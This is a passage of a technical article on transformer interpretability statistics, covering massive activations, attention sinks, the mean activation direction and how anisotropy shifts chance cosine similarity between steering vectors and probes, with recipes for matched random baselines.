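where s is a direction that all these coordinates share and λₖ is a large constant for coordinate k. If the input lies along s, all of these coordinates become huge together, in fixed proportions. For most tokens s · x is small, and squaring makes the difference larger.

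The first token almost always lies along s because it can attend only to itself. Each token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens add up to 1, so the first token gives itself a weight of 1. This reduces the attention step to a fixed linear map, which moves nearly any token towards s. When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item first, more than 98% of the items produced massive activations in every model they tested. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

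Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model rescales the activation:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Suppose two of 4,096 coordinates are 1,000 and 500 and all the others are 1 or −1. The length of this vector is about 1,120, so normalisation multiplies every coordinate by 64/1,120, or 0.057. The large coordinates become 57 and 29, and the rest, which distinguish this token from others, shrink to 0.057 or −0.057. These small coordinates make up 0.3% of the squared length, so the next layer receives nearly identical inputs for any two tokens with these massive activations, whatever words they represent.

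This near-constant vector is easy for attention to target. Each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Tokens with massive activations have almost the same key in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the others, so most of the attention goes to the first token. Such a token is called an attention sink.

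Attention sinks don't require massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
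| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Training settings also affect how large the activations become. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, the largest activation in the standard design reached 12,275. McClendon and colleagues find in a smaller model that the peak is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength. They also find that Adam's scaling helps sustain the large coordinates, because the raw gradients that support them are too weak to offset the decay. Which coordinates become large depends on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seed have no overlap among their top three coordinates, so a list of rogue dimensions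 from one training run can't be reused for another.

### Does a trained model need its massive activations?

A model that has massive activations may rely on them, even though a model trained without them can do well. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* tests this by replacing the extreme values at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-7B raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to almost 9,000, but the same change in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B alters perplexity by less than 1%. Setting the values to their average over other texts leaves perplexity in Llama-2-7B at 5.13, so this model relies on the extreme values being present but not on how they vary.

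*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) reports much greater damage in GPT-2. Fixing the three most extreme coordinates at zero or at their median raised the model's loss from 3.8 to 8.3, while fixing random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The two interventions differ in scope, since Li fixed these coordinates for every token at every layer, which also removes whatever they carry for ordinary tokens. Li's intervention cut the average attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but the attention sinks survived in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

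Perplexity may also not reflect some of the damage. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) zeroes the four largest activations in a small image model. This reduces the share of predictions that survive an adversarial attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing random activations has little effect.

Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations are functional. Vemula trained small models with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model reads its predictions. The outlier at the first token reappeared in the protected stream, and a penalty on writing to that stream made the outlier more persistent. This shows that training tends to produce such outliers but is weaker evidence that models need them. In the same experiments, normalising the queries and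 keys reduced the largest coordinate from 28 times the median to 7 times, with about the same loss.

### The mean direction as a threshold

*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) finds that the common mean direction in the middle layers of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, accumulates from block to block. Nearly every attention and feed-forward block adds a small vector that partly points the same way. The shift of token embeddings does not account for the direction in this model, because the mean embedding is very short and almost perpendicular to the mean activation of deep layers. From layer 2 to layer 28, the average length of the activations grows fivefold, while the length of the mean vector stays between 0.33 and 0.44 of that average. These figures leave out the first 16 positions of each text, where massive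 activations are common.

According to Tuomi, this mean keeps the typical feed-forward unit switched off. Each unit computes w · x + b from its normalised input x and is mostly inactive when the result is negative. Averaged over a body of text, the result is w · m + b, where m is the mean input. In layer 10 the median of w · m is −1.23, while the median of the bias b is only −0.02. The negative average therefore comes mainly from the constant part of the input, although one might expect it to come from the bias. The equation for the average holds for any network, so the evidence for this explanation is the sign and size of w · m. In a copy of Phi-2 with random weights, w · m is negative for only about half of the units.

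To test this causally, Tuomi removed the projection onto the mean direction from every activation entering layer 10, apart from the first 16 positions. The share of units with an output above 0.5 rose about ninefold, from 1% to nearly 10%. As a control, Tuomi subtracted vectors of the same lengths along a random direction, which raised the share by only 0.15 percentage points. Removing the mean direction changed the model's predictions by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.02 for the control. Removing the mean at every measured layer from layer 6 onwards gave a divergence of 4.38.

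The random direction is a weak control because it comes from the isotropic baseline, and activations vary little along most such directions. A stricter test would subtract the same amount along a high-variance direction.

Removing the projection also shortens the activation, and normalisation then enlarges the rest. Tuomi therefore ran a replacement test, moving the projection onto another direction while keeping its size. Moving it onto a random direction released the units almost as much as removing it did. Moving it onto layer 18's mean direction, which has a cosine of 0.94 with layer 10's, hardly changed activity, and the divergence was only 0.004. So the units respond to this particular direction, and the length of the activation does not explain the effect.

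The replacement test covers only one layer of Phi-2, but the removal result also holds in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In those two models, removing the mean direction raised the share of positions at which a typical unit is active by about 0.3, compared with 0.0001 for the control. Tuomi also measured w · m in eight models from other series and found the same pattern in six. The exceptions are two OPT models, where a bias in the normalisation step cancels the effect of the mean. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 in a larger OPT model, so a strong mean direction is not in itself evidence that a model uses it this way.

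In Phi-2, the mean direction is also distinct from the massive activations. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between them is at most 0.27, and removing the mean harms the model while zeroing the massive activations does not. In some other models, the mean lies mostly along the coordinates with massive activations, and the two are harder to separate.

### Removing the mean from a measurement or from the model

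Researchers who subtract the mean before comparing activations change only a saved copy, so the model's output is unaffected. Tuomi subtracted the mean direction while the model was running, so every later layer received the altered activations. The resulting damage is not an argument against mean-centering saved activations, which Tuomi considers the right step for many questions. The model may still use the mean even if centering makes cosines more informative.

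A model can also need a component that is irrelevant to whether two concepts are related. For example, Llama-2-7B fails without its massive activations but works normally when they are the same for every text. In Phi-2, a mean with 0.33 to 0.44 of the typical activation length would by itself give unrelated activations an average cosine of roughly 0.11 to 0.19. This similarity comes from the thresholds of the feed-forward units and carries no information about the concepts.

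However, the mean is constant only within a given kind of text. In Phi-2, the mean directions for prose and for code have a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84. Subtracting activations on prose from activations on code therefore doesn't fully cancel the mean, and the resulting direction contains part of the difference between the two means.

Steering changes activations while the model is running, so it matters how the model uses the mean. A steering vector that partly lies along the mean direction can shift the thresholds of many units at once, whatever concept it is meant to represent. Tuomi found that noise along the mean direction disturbs Phi-2's predictions 8 to 42 times as much as equally strong noise along a random direction. A steering vector could therefore have a much larger effect than a random vector of the same length simply because it overlaps with the mean.

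## How far does anisotropy shift the similarity expected by chance?

The cosine between two random vectors from an isotropic distribution in d dimensions has a typical magnitude of 1/√d. For an anisotropic distribution, almost the same calculation gives 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. The dimension d then matters only as an upper limit on PR.

### From 1/√d to 1/√PR

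Take two independent draws u and v with zero mean and covariance matrix Σ, and measure both along the principal directions of Σ. This rotation changes no angles, and it makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The dot product u · v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ, which averages zero. To find its variance, square the sum. A cross term such as u₁v₁u₂v₂ averages zero because u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated. The terms uᵢ²vᵢ² remain, and each averages λᵢ². Therefore

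E[(u · v)²] = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d² = tr(Σ²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The squared length of each vector averages tr(Σ). Dividing by these average lengths gives

typical cosine ≈ √tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ) = 1/√PR

"Typical" means the root-mean-square, which is also the standard deviation of the cosines because they average about zero. The formula's only approximation is that it uses average lengths instead of the actual ones. Ma and Li (2026), in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, derive the same result for a quantum computing problem and note that the result requires a PR well above 1. When all eigenvalues are equal, PR is d and the formula reduces to the isotropic one.

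*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) finds that cosines have a variance of 1/d when a d-dimensional embedding space has the same variance in every direction. It predicts a larger variance for embeddings that are only centred. An effective number of dimensions can therefore also be calculated from the variance of the cosines, by taking its inverse.

In the running example, two concept directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0.2. If these directions come from a cloud with a PR of 40, close to the 43 measured for an OLMo model, the typical chance cosine is 0.158, and 0.2 is 1.3 standard deviations from zero instead of 12.8. If 40 directions shared the variance equally, about 21% of unrelated pairs would have a cosine beyond ±0.2. The PR would have to be at least 225 for 0.2 to be three standard deviations from zero. The small models that Oskin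 trained have a PR of roughly ten in their middle layers, which makes the typical chance cosine about 0.3.

Other measures of dimension can't replace PR in this formula. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* points out that effective rank, which is based on entropy, is more sensitive than PR to the many small eigenvalues. The number of directions needed to cover 98% of the variance is even less suitable, because it can be in the thousands when PR is below 4.

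PR also has to be estimated, and small samples make it too low. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) gives the example of 256 samples from a round Gaussian with 64 dimensions. Their covariance matrix has a PR of about 51 instead of 64. For n independent samples, a good approximation is

1/PR(estimated) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n

and 1/64 + 1/256 is indeed 1/51.2. A cloud with a true PR of 400 would appear to have a PR of 80 if a researcher sampled only 100 activations, and the chance cosine would come out at 0.11 instead of 0.05. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so they count for fewer samples than their number suggests.

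### What the mean adds, and what subtraction removes

Raw activations also share a mean vector μ. Write u = μ + a and v = μ + b, where a and b are independent deviations from the mean. The dot product is then

u · v = ‖μ‖² + μ · a + μ · b + a · b

and the last three terms average zero. Each squared length averages ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ), so

expected cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ))

If the mean vector μ is 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, the expected cosine is 0.4², or 0.16. This shifts the centre of the null distribution, but stretching still determines most of its width. With a PR of 40 and little variance along μ, the standard deviation is about 0.13. A cosine of 0.2 between two raw activations is then only 0.3 standard deviations above the centre. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) derives a mean and variance for the cosine between Gaussian vectors with nonzero means.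 The derivation is also approximate, because the expected length of such a vector is intractable.

A difference-of-means direction doesn't contain this shared mean. Suppose that the labels are meaningless, so the n₁ activations on one side and the n₂ on the other come from the same distribution. The means cancel, and the difference between the two averages has the covariance matrix

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) Σ

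Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves PR unchanged, so the typical cosine between two random differences is still 1/√PR. Collecting more examples shortens these differences but doesn't make them less similar, because cosine ignores length.

Real concept directions contain more than sampling noise. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts from matched stories that express a concept or its opposite. When they built the same direction twice from separate sets of stories, the cosine between the two versions was 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per side and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. If each version is the same signal plus independent noise, this cosine equals the signal's share of the squared length, so noise makes up more than half of the squared length with eight stories per side and less than a tenth with 128.

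For well-estimated directions, the relevant covariance is that of the differences across concepts, which can differ from the covariance of single activations. The corrected figure of 1.3 standard deviations therefore applies only if concept differences also have a PR of about 40.

The same study shows how much similarity can remain after subtraction. It used stories in five languages, and for each concept the researchers subtracted the direction found in the other four languages from the one found in Mandarin. Any constant mean cancels in these offsets, but the average absolute cosine between the offsets for different concepts was still roughly 0.12 to 0.20, which is 10 to 15 times the average between random directions. A single shared component explained 18 to 25% of the variation in the offsets.

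### When one direction dominates

If one direction carries a share p of the total variance, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least p² times the square of that total. PR therefore can't exceed 1/p², and the formula gives a chance cosine of at least p. A single coordinate with 32% of the variance limits PR to just under 10. For the Mandarin offsets, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.18 to 0.25, slightly more than the measured average.

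Much smaller shares matter too. If one eigenvalue is 1 + s and all the others are 1, then, as Ma and Li calculate,

PR = (d + s)² / (d + 2s + s²)

In 4,096 dimensions, a direction with just 2.7% of the variance is enough to roughly double the chance cosine.

The approximation becomes less accurate as PR falls because vector lengths vary more. For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/PR) times its average. This is 2% for isotropic activations in 4,096 dimensions, 22% at a PR of 40 and 45% at a PR of 10. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) finds the same relative variance, 2/PR, when it measures a random direction against a matrix built from a model's gradients. In Pythia-410M that matrix has a median PR of about 85, which implies a relative standard deviation of about 15%.

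These fluctuations make the formula overstate the typical cosine. Two vectors have a large dot product mostly when both extend unusually far along the dominant direction. Such vectors are also longer than average, and dividing by their actual lengths makes the cosine smaller. The table gives the size of the error for Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, with the remaining variance shared equally:

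| Share of variance in one direction | PR | 1/√PR | Actual typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1,040 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 15.8% | 40 | 0.158 | 0.129 |
| 32% | 9.8 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The distribution is also far from normal, with most cosines near zero and a few very large. In the second row, about 13% of unrelated pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.2, compared with 21% when 40 directions share the variance equally. PR is 40 in both cases, so PR alone isn't enough to calculate a p-value.

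A researcher who has the vectors can avoid the approximation by first scaling each one to length 1. Let û be a scaled vector and M the average of ûûᵀ, the matrix of products of û's coordinates. The eigenvalues of M add up to 1, and the mean squared cosine between independent draws is exactly tr(M²), or 1/PR(M). M is computed without subtracting the mean, so this figure includes the mean's effect. For Feucht's two-dimensional ellipse, the approximation 1/√PR gives 0.86, and the exact calculation gives the 0.76 quoted earlier.

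### Directions from two different clouds

Researchers also compare directions from different layers, or from text and images. If the two clouds have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the same derivation gives

mean squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / (tr(Σ₁) tr(Σ₂))

The inverse of this ratio has the form of a quantity called the effective number of shared dimensions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) notes that this quantity becomes the participation ratio when both datasets are the same. Chance cosines are large when the two clouds stretch along the same directions, and can be smaller than 1/√d when they stretch along perpendicular ones.

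If either cloud is isotropic, the ratio is exactly 1/d, however stretched the other one is. Comparing a concept direction with isotropic random vectors therefore always gives about 1/√d. Such a test can't detect anisotropy or show how similar two unrelated concept directions would be.

### Overlap with a subspace

Under isotropy, a fixed k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of a random vector's squared length on average, so the cosine between the two is typically √(k/d). Now suppose that k independent draws from a stretched, centred cloud span the subspace. Each captures about 1/PR of the squared length of a new draw. As long as k is much smaller than PR, the k draws are nearly perpendicular, so their shares add up to about k/PR. The typical cosine with the subspace is then

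√(k/PR) instead of √(k/d)

For k = 10 and a PR of 40 in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.5 instead of 0.05.

The estimate fails for a subspace made of the top principal directions, because their share of a typical draw's squared length matches their share of the variance. In the example where one direction holds 15.8% of the variance, that direction captures 15.8% of the squared length on average, while 1/PR is only 2.5%. In Qwen3-8B, where two directions cover 98% of the variance, nearly every centred activation would lie almost entirely in the subspace they span.

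Angles between subspaces shift in a similar way. The baseline of 88.7 degrees in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* comes from isotropic vectors. If the subspaces came from data with a PR of 40, the cosines would be about ten times larger, and the average angle would be around 77 degrees. A measured angle of 80 degrees would then look like chance, even though it would look like evidence of alignment when compared with the isotropic baseline.

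A similar problem affects experiments that remove a direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures how much projecting out a direction reduces the separation between activations with and without a concept. Removing the concept direction reduces the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random isotropic direction reduces it by about 1/d. The median ratio between the two effects is 2,552. The paper warns that this ratio doubles whenever a model's width doubles, simply because 1/d halves. If control directions overlapped with the concept direction as much as random draws from a cloud with a participation ratio of 40 overlap with each other, removing one would reduce the separation by about 1/40. The ratio would then be around 27 at any width, which is still a large effect.

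### Two studies that calibrate steering vectors by 1/√d

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they built one steering vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images, and compared the two. They count a cosine as above the random baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, which is about 0.03. In UniAR, a model with 4,096 coordinates, five concepts clearly pass:

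| Concept | Cosine | Standard deviations, using 1/√d | Standard deviations, if PR = 40 | PR needed for two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 39 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 30 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Age | 0.31 | 20 | 2.0 | 42 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 13 | 1.3 | 100 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 9 | 0.9 | 204 |

Zeng and colleagues also report that two random UniAR activations of the same kind have an average cosine of about 0.75. They correctly note that a constant offset cancels in each steering vector, so centering the activations doesn't change these vectors. But this cancellation removes only the effect of the offset, and whether the cosines in the table exceed chance still depends on the effective number of dimensions that the text and image differences share.

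A PR of 40 is only an illustration, and some of the results suggest that it is too low. In Emu3.5, another of the three models, seven of the eight cosines lie between −0.02 and 0.09. A chance spread of 0.158 would rarely produce so many small values. The root-mean-square of those seven is 0.044, which suggests that the model has at least several hundred shared dimensions. In UniAR, three concepts have cosines within ±0.03, which is weaker evidence in the same direction. The colour and emotion results would still stand out from chance under quite strong anisotropy. The results for cleanness and chaos depend on the actual number of shared dimensions, as does the study's count of 30 cosines above the threshold, out of 42 in UniAR and Liquid, the third model.

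The main result doesn't depend on the threshold, because it comes from an AI judge that compared steered outputs with unsteered ones and identified which showed more of a concept. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. More similar vectors also transferred better from text to images in UniAR, and this rank correlation (0.76) doesn't depend on the threshold either. In Emu3.5, text vectors steered images slightly better on average than image vectors did, even though the cosines between the two were near zero.

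Nguyen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for their hint vectors. Three of these vectors align in Gemma-3 12B, with cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. Those cosines would still be 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations from zero if the vectors shared only 40 dimensions. Anisotropy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity, although the vectors are not fully independent because all four hints were planted in the same set of questions.

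The threshold matters more for the fourth vector. Its cosines with the other three are −0.13 to −0.20, or 8 to 12 standard deviations under isotropy, yet the study calls it unaligned. That description is reasonable if the chance spread is around 0.16, but it conflicts with the study's threshold. The moderate alignment in Qwen-3.5 9B is also less certain. In that model, vectors from three separate question sets have cosines of 0.33 to 0.46, or 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations assuming 40 shared dimensions. Steering had little effect in the model, so Nguyen and colleagues use this case to argue that alignment doesn't predict successful steering.

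1/√d appears to be the right baseline for one of their comparisons, between the difference-of-means vectors and steering vectors optimised by gradient descent until the model produced the desired text. The twelve cosines between the two kinds of vector have a root-mean-square of 0.021, close to the isotropic value of 0.016 to 0.020, as the formula for two clouds predicts if the optimised vectors are roughly isotropic. Both kinds changed behaviour by similar amounts, so the conclusion that similar effects don't require similar directions holds under either baseline.

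The behavioural results don't involve cosines. In Gemma-3 12B, steering with a vector built from one kind of hint increased acknowledgment of another kind about as much as steering with the second kind's own vector. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, steering raised the share of responses that acknowledged the hint from 62% to 89%. Among responses that gave the hinted answer, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

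## How can random directions be matched to the data?

The formula 1/√PR gives only the typical size of a chance cosine, but a p-value requires the whole null distribution. No formula predicts how much a random steering vector changes a model's behaviour. In both cases, a researcher can draw many random directions that share certain properties with real activations, compute the same statistic for each, and count how often it is at least as large as the statistic for the real direction. Methods differ in which properties they preserve.

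| Recipe | Keeps | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic draws of matched length | Number of dimensions, length | Everything else | Would any vector of this length do the same? |
| Each coordinate shuffled across examples | Each coordinate's distribution | Correlations between coordinates | Do uneven coordinates alone explain the result? |
| Coordinates shuffled within one vector | The vector's length and set of values | Which coordinate holds which value | Does it matter where the large values are? |
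| Draws from N(0, Σ), or differences of two | All variances and correlations | Clusters, heavy tails | Does the shape of the cloud explain the result? |
| Differences of two real activations | Σ, clusters, heavy tails | Any consistent contrast | Does the direction stand out from ordinary differences between texts? |
| Draws inside the top principal directions | The subspace with the most variance | Everything outside it, and relative variances inside | Would any high-variance direction do? |
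| Real eigenvalues, random eigenvectors | The amount of stretching | Which directions are stretched | Does it matter where the variance lies? |
| Permuted labels or flipped pairs | The examples and the procedure | The link between examples and labels | Do the labels matter? |
| Arbitrary word sets | Prompts, averaging, baseline words | The meaning that unites a set | Does this concept stand out from arbitrary words? |

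### Recipes without correlations

An isotropic draw of matched length starts from a vector g of independent standard normal numbers and rescales it to the length r of the real vector:

v = r · g / ‖g‖

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report where in a text a researcher injected a concept vector, and uses isotropic random directions of the same length as a control. With the random directions, the three models found the right position in 0 to 6.7% of trials, far less often than with concept vectors. This rules out the explanation that the models detect any sufficiently large disturbance. They might still detect a direction along which activations vary a lot but which represents no particular concept. The control doesn't test this, because isotropic random directions have only small components along such directions.

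Shuffling each coordinate across examples means taking a table of activations, with one row per example and one column per coordinate, and permuting each column separately. Each row of the shuffled table, minus the average row, is a random direction. The shuffle keeps every coordinate's variance, so a rogue dimension stays where it was, but it removes the correlations between coordinates. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* applies this shuffle to activations at the control token just before a chat model's reply, where the study looks for the decision to refuse a request. In four models, the participation ratio there is between 8.6 and 14.7, only 4 to 8% of its value after shuffling. Because the variances are the same before and after, the low ratios must come from correlations.

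Correlations between coordinates can matter even with a rogue dimension. In the same study, at positions that carry ordinary text, the largest coordinate of a Llama model holds 32% of the variance. That alone would allow a participation ratio of nearly 10, but the actual ratio is 1.5. At least two thirds of the variance must therefore lie along one direction that combines several coordinates, and shuffling the columns would remove the correlations that create this direction.

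Shuffling the coordinates within a single vector looks similar but is a poor match. It might turn (10, 1, −1, 1) into (1, −1, 10, 1), which puts the large value in a coordinate where real activations have none. Each value is equally likely to land anywhere, so all coordinates end up with the same variance. If the coordinates of two vectors each average zero, the root-mean-square cosine over all ways of shuffling one of them is exactly

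1/√(d − 1)

In 4,096 dimensions this is nearly equal to the isotropic value. The shuffled vector contains the same numbers as the real one, but on average it's no better as a baseline than Gaussian noise.

### Draws with the covariance of real activations

The recipe for a covariance-matched null has three steps:

1. Collect activations, subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Find a matrix A for which AAᵀ = Σ.
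3. Draw a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and compute v = Az.

The covariance of z is the identity matrix, so the covariance of Az is AAᵀ, which is Σ. The usual notation for such draws is N(0, Σ). Feucht describes three ways to find A: the Cholesky decomposition, which gives a triangular matrix; the principal directions, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue; and the symmetric square root Σ^½. They turn the same z into different vectors, but the distribution of the vectors is the same. For Feucht's ellipse, with variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8, the Cholesky decomposition gives

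v = (0.95z₁, −0.84z₁ + 1.67z₂)

The first coordinate has variance 0.95², or 0.9, and the second has variance 0.84² + 1.67², or 3.5. Their covariance is −0.95 × 0.84, or −0.8.

Multiplying each of n centred activations by its own standard normal number, adding the results and dividing by √n also gives a random vector with exactly the covariance of the sample. This method doesn't require Σ.

To test how much of a direction lies in a k-dimensional subspace, one also projects each random draw onto the subspace for comparison. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* does this for a three-dimensional subspace in an OLMo model, at a position where the participation ratio (PR) is 14.7. The approximation √(k/PR) gives a typical cosine of 0.45 with the subspace, which is consistent with the simulation, where 95% of the values were below 0.557.

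Another version draws two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance Σ of real ones, and subtracts one from the other. The means cancel, and the difference has covariance 2Σ. When both are scaled to length 1, this difference has the same distribution as a single draw from N(0, Σ).

If a random direction is the difference between two activations, neither should be the activation that the experiment perturbs. Daniel (2024), who perturbed activations in GPT-2 Small, found this problem in an earlier experiment by Heimersheim, which moved an activation x towards a random activation a. The direction a − x contains −x. If the activations are centred, its cosine with −x is about 1/√2, so about half of its squared length comes from removing part of the original activation. Daniel found that such directions changed the output more than differences between two unrelated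 activations did.

The same subtraction works with two real activations. The covariance is again 2Σ, but the differences keep the clusters and heavy tails that a Gaussian lacks. If an activation is a constant vector plus a weighted sum of feature directions, as many interpretability researchers assume, the constant cancels and the difference is a combination of real features. Some of these features have negative weights, which Daniel doesn't expect to be as meaningful to the model. A random pair may also differ in the concept being tested. A researcher can avoid this by drawing both activations from texts with the same label.

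### The null for a difference of means and the null for a probe

N(0, Σ) describes single activations, but it also suits difference-of-means directions. An average of n independent activations has covariance Σ/n. With random labels, the difference δ between averages of n₁ and n₂ activations therefore has the covariance given earlier:

Cov(δ) = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) Σ

The factor in front of Σ affects only the length, so single draws from N(0, Σ) can stand in for δ. Averaging also makes δ closer to Gaussian than the activations themselves. For difference-of-means directions, draws from N(0, Σ) can therefore be a better match than differences of two real activations, which are more realistic individually but involve no averaging.

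This argument doesn't apply to matched pairs. If each pair is two versions of one sentence, taking the difference cancels much of the variation between sentences, and the covariance of the differences can have a different shape from Σ. The random directions should then be drawn using the covariance of the differences.

Probes need another null as well. The classic discriminant probe is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

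It divides the difference of means by the variance along each principal direction, so directions in which activations vary a lot count for less. Let c stand for 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. With random labels, the component of δ along principal direction i has variance cλᵢ. Dividing the component by λᵢ divides its variance by λᵢ², which leaves c/λᵢ. In matrix form,

Cov(w) = Σ⁻¹(cΣ)Σ⁻¹ = cΣ⁻¹

Chance probes therefore vary most along the directions where chance differences of means vary least. With eigenvalues of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction accounts for 77% of the expected squared length of the difference of means δ but only 3% of that of the probe w. The participation ratio is 1.64 for Σ and 3.19 for Σ⁻¹, so the cosine between two unrelated probes is typically closer to zero than the cosine between two unrelated differences of means. With eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, the order reverses, and the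 ratio is 3.02 for Σ and 1.06 for Σ⁻¹, because the direction with almost no variance dominates chance probes.

The formula for two clouds also gives the chance similarity between a difference of means and an unrelated probe. Its mean square is approximately

d / (tr(Σ) tr(Σ⁻¹))

which is never more than 1/d. A researcher who compares the two kinds of direction should therefore expect even less similarity by chance than under isotropy.

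Most probes in practice are regularised, which means that training penalises large weights. For the discriminant probe this amounts to replacing Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + rI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and r sets the strength of the penalty. The chance variance along principal direction i becomes

cλᵢ / (λᵢ + r)²

This is largest for directions whose variance is close to r. The null is close to Σ⁻¹ when r is small and close to Σ when r is large, so a heavily regularised probe behaves like a difference of means. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) also notes that regularisation biases its logistic regression probes towards high-variance directions. Logistic regression has no equally simple formula, so the safest way to get a null is to permute the labels and retrain the probe with the same settings.

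### Fixing the subspace or the eigenvalues

A stricter control than isotropic noise draws only from the k principal directions with the most variance. If U is the matrix of those directions and a is a vector of k standard normal numbers, the draw is

v = Ua / ‖Ua‖

*SteerCheck* uses a subspace of k = 8 dimensions. Draws within it are isotropic, so all eight directions count equally even if one has far more variance than the rest. If a share s of a steering vector's squared length lies in the subspace, its typical cosine with a draw is √(s/k). For a vector in Qwen3-14B meant to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), *SteerCheck* reports that these cosines have a standard deviation of 0.338, which implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace. The vector's cosines with isotropic draws from the full space have a standard deviation of 0.014,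 so the two controls test very different claims about it.

One can also keep the eigenvalues and randomise the eigenvectors. Acharya and colleagues build a matrix

Σ_fake = VΛVᵀ

where Λ contains the real eigenvalues and V is a random rotation. To get V they apply a QR decomposition, a standard way of extracting perpendicular directions from a matrix. They use Σ_fake to test whether the particular directions of high variance help to transfer concepts between languages, or whether the eigenvalues alone account for any benefit. For this they repeat the whole analysis with five random rotations.

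The rotation has to stay fixed within each repetition. Two draws from the same Σ_fake are as similar as two draws from the real Σ, because the eigenvalues are the same. But if the researcher picks a new rotation for every draw, all directions become equally likely, which gives the isotropic baseline again. Even when the rotation is fixed within each repetition, the squared cosine with any given real direction averages 1/d across repetitions. The recipe is therefore useful for testing a complete analysis but not a single cosine with a real direction.

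### Repeating the procedure on meaningless inputs

The remaining recipes run the researcher's own procedure on inputs without the claimed structure, rather than modeling the activations. They therefore also reproduce any similarity that the procedure creates.

Permuting labels means pooling the examples, reassigning their labels at random and recomputing the direction. For a difference of means, the covariance over all permutations is (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)S, where S is the covariance of the pooled sample. This is the same formula as for random labels, but with the actual examples instead of a Gaussian. One drawback is that S includes the real separation between the two groups, so some of the random directions can resemble the one being tested.

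For paired examples, the sign-randomised null reverses each pair with a probability of one half. If dᵢ is the difference within pair i and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, the direction is

v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₙdₙ) / n

This test is fair only if, without the claimed effect, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. If the positive prompts are always longer, for example, flipping removes the difference in length along with the difference in concept, so a direction that represents only length could pass.

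Having few pairs also limits how low the p-value can go. Some of the concepts that Acharya and colleagues study have only four word pairs. Four pairs allow 16 sign patterns, so a flipping test on them cannot give a p-value below 1/16.

In a later experiment, *SteerCheck* gives eight pairs in each block of 16 a plus sign and the other eight a minus sign. This cancels whatever all the pairs have in common, including the concept itself. But the real labelling has only plus signs, so it isn't one of these patterns, and the usual argument for an exact p-value no longer applies.

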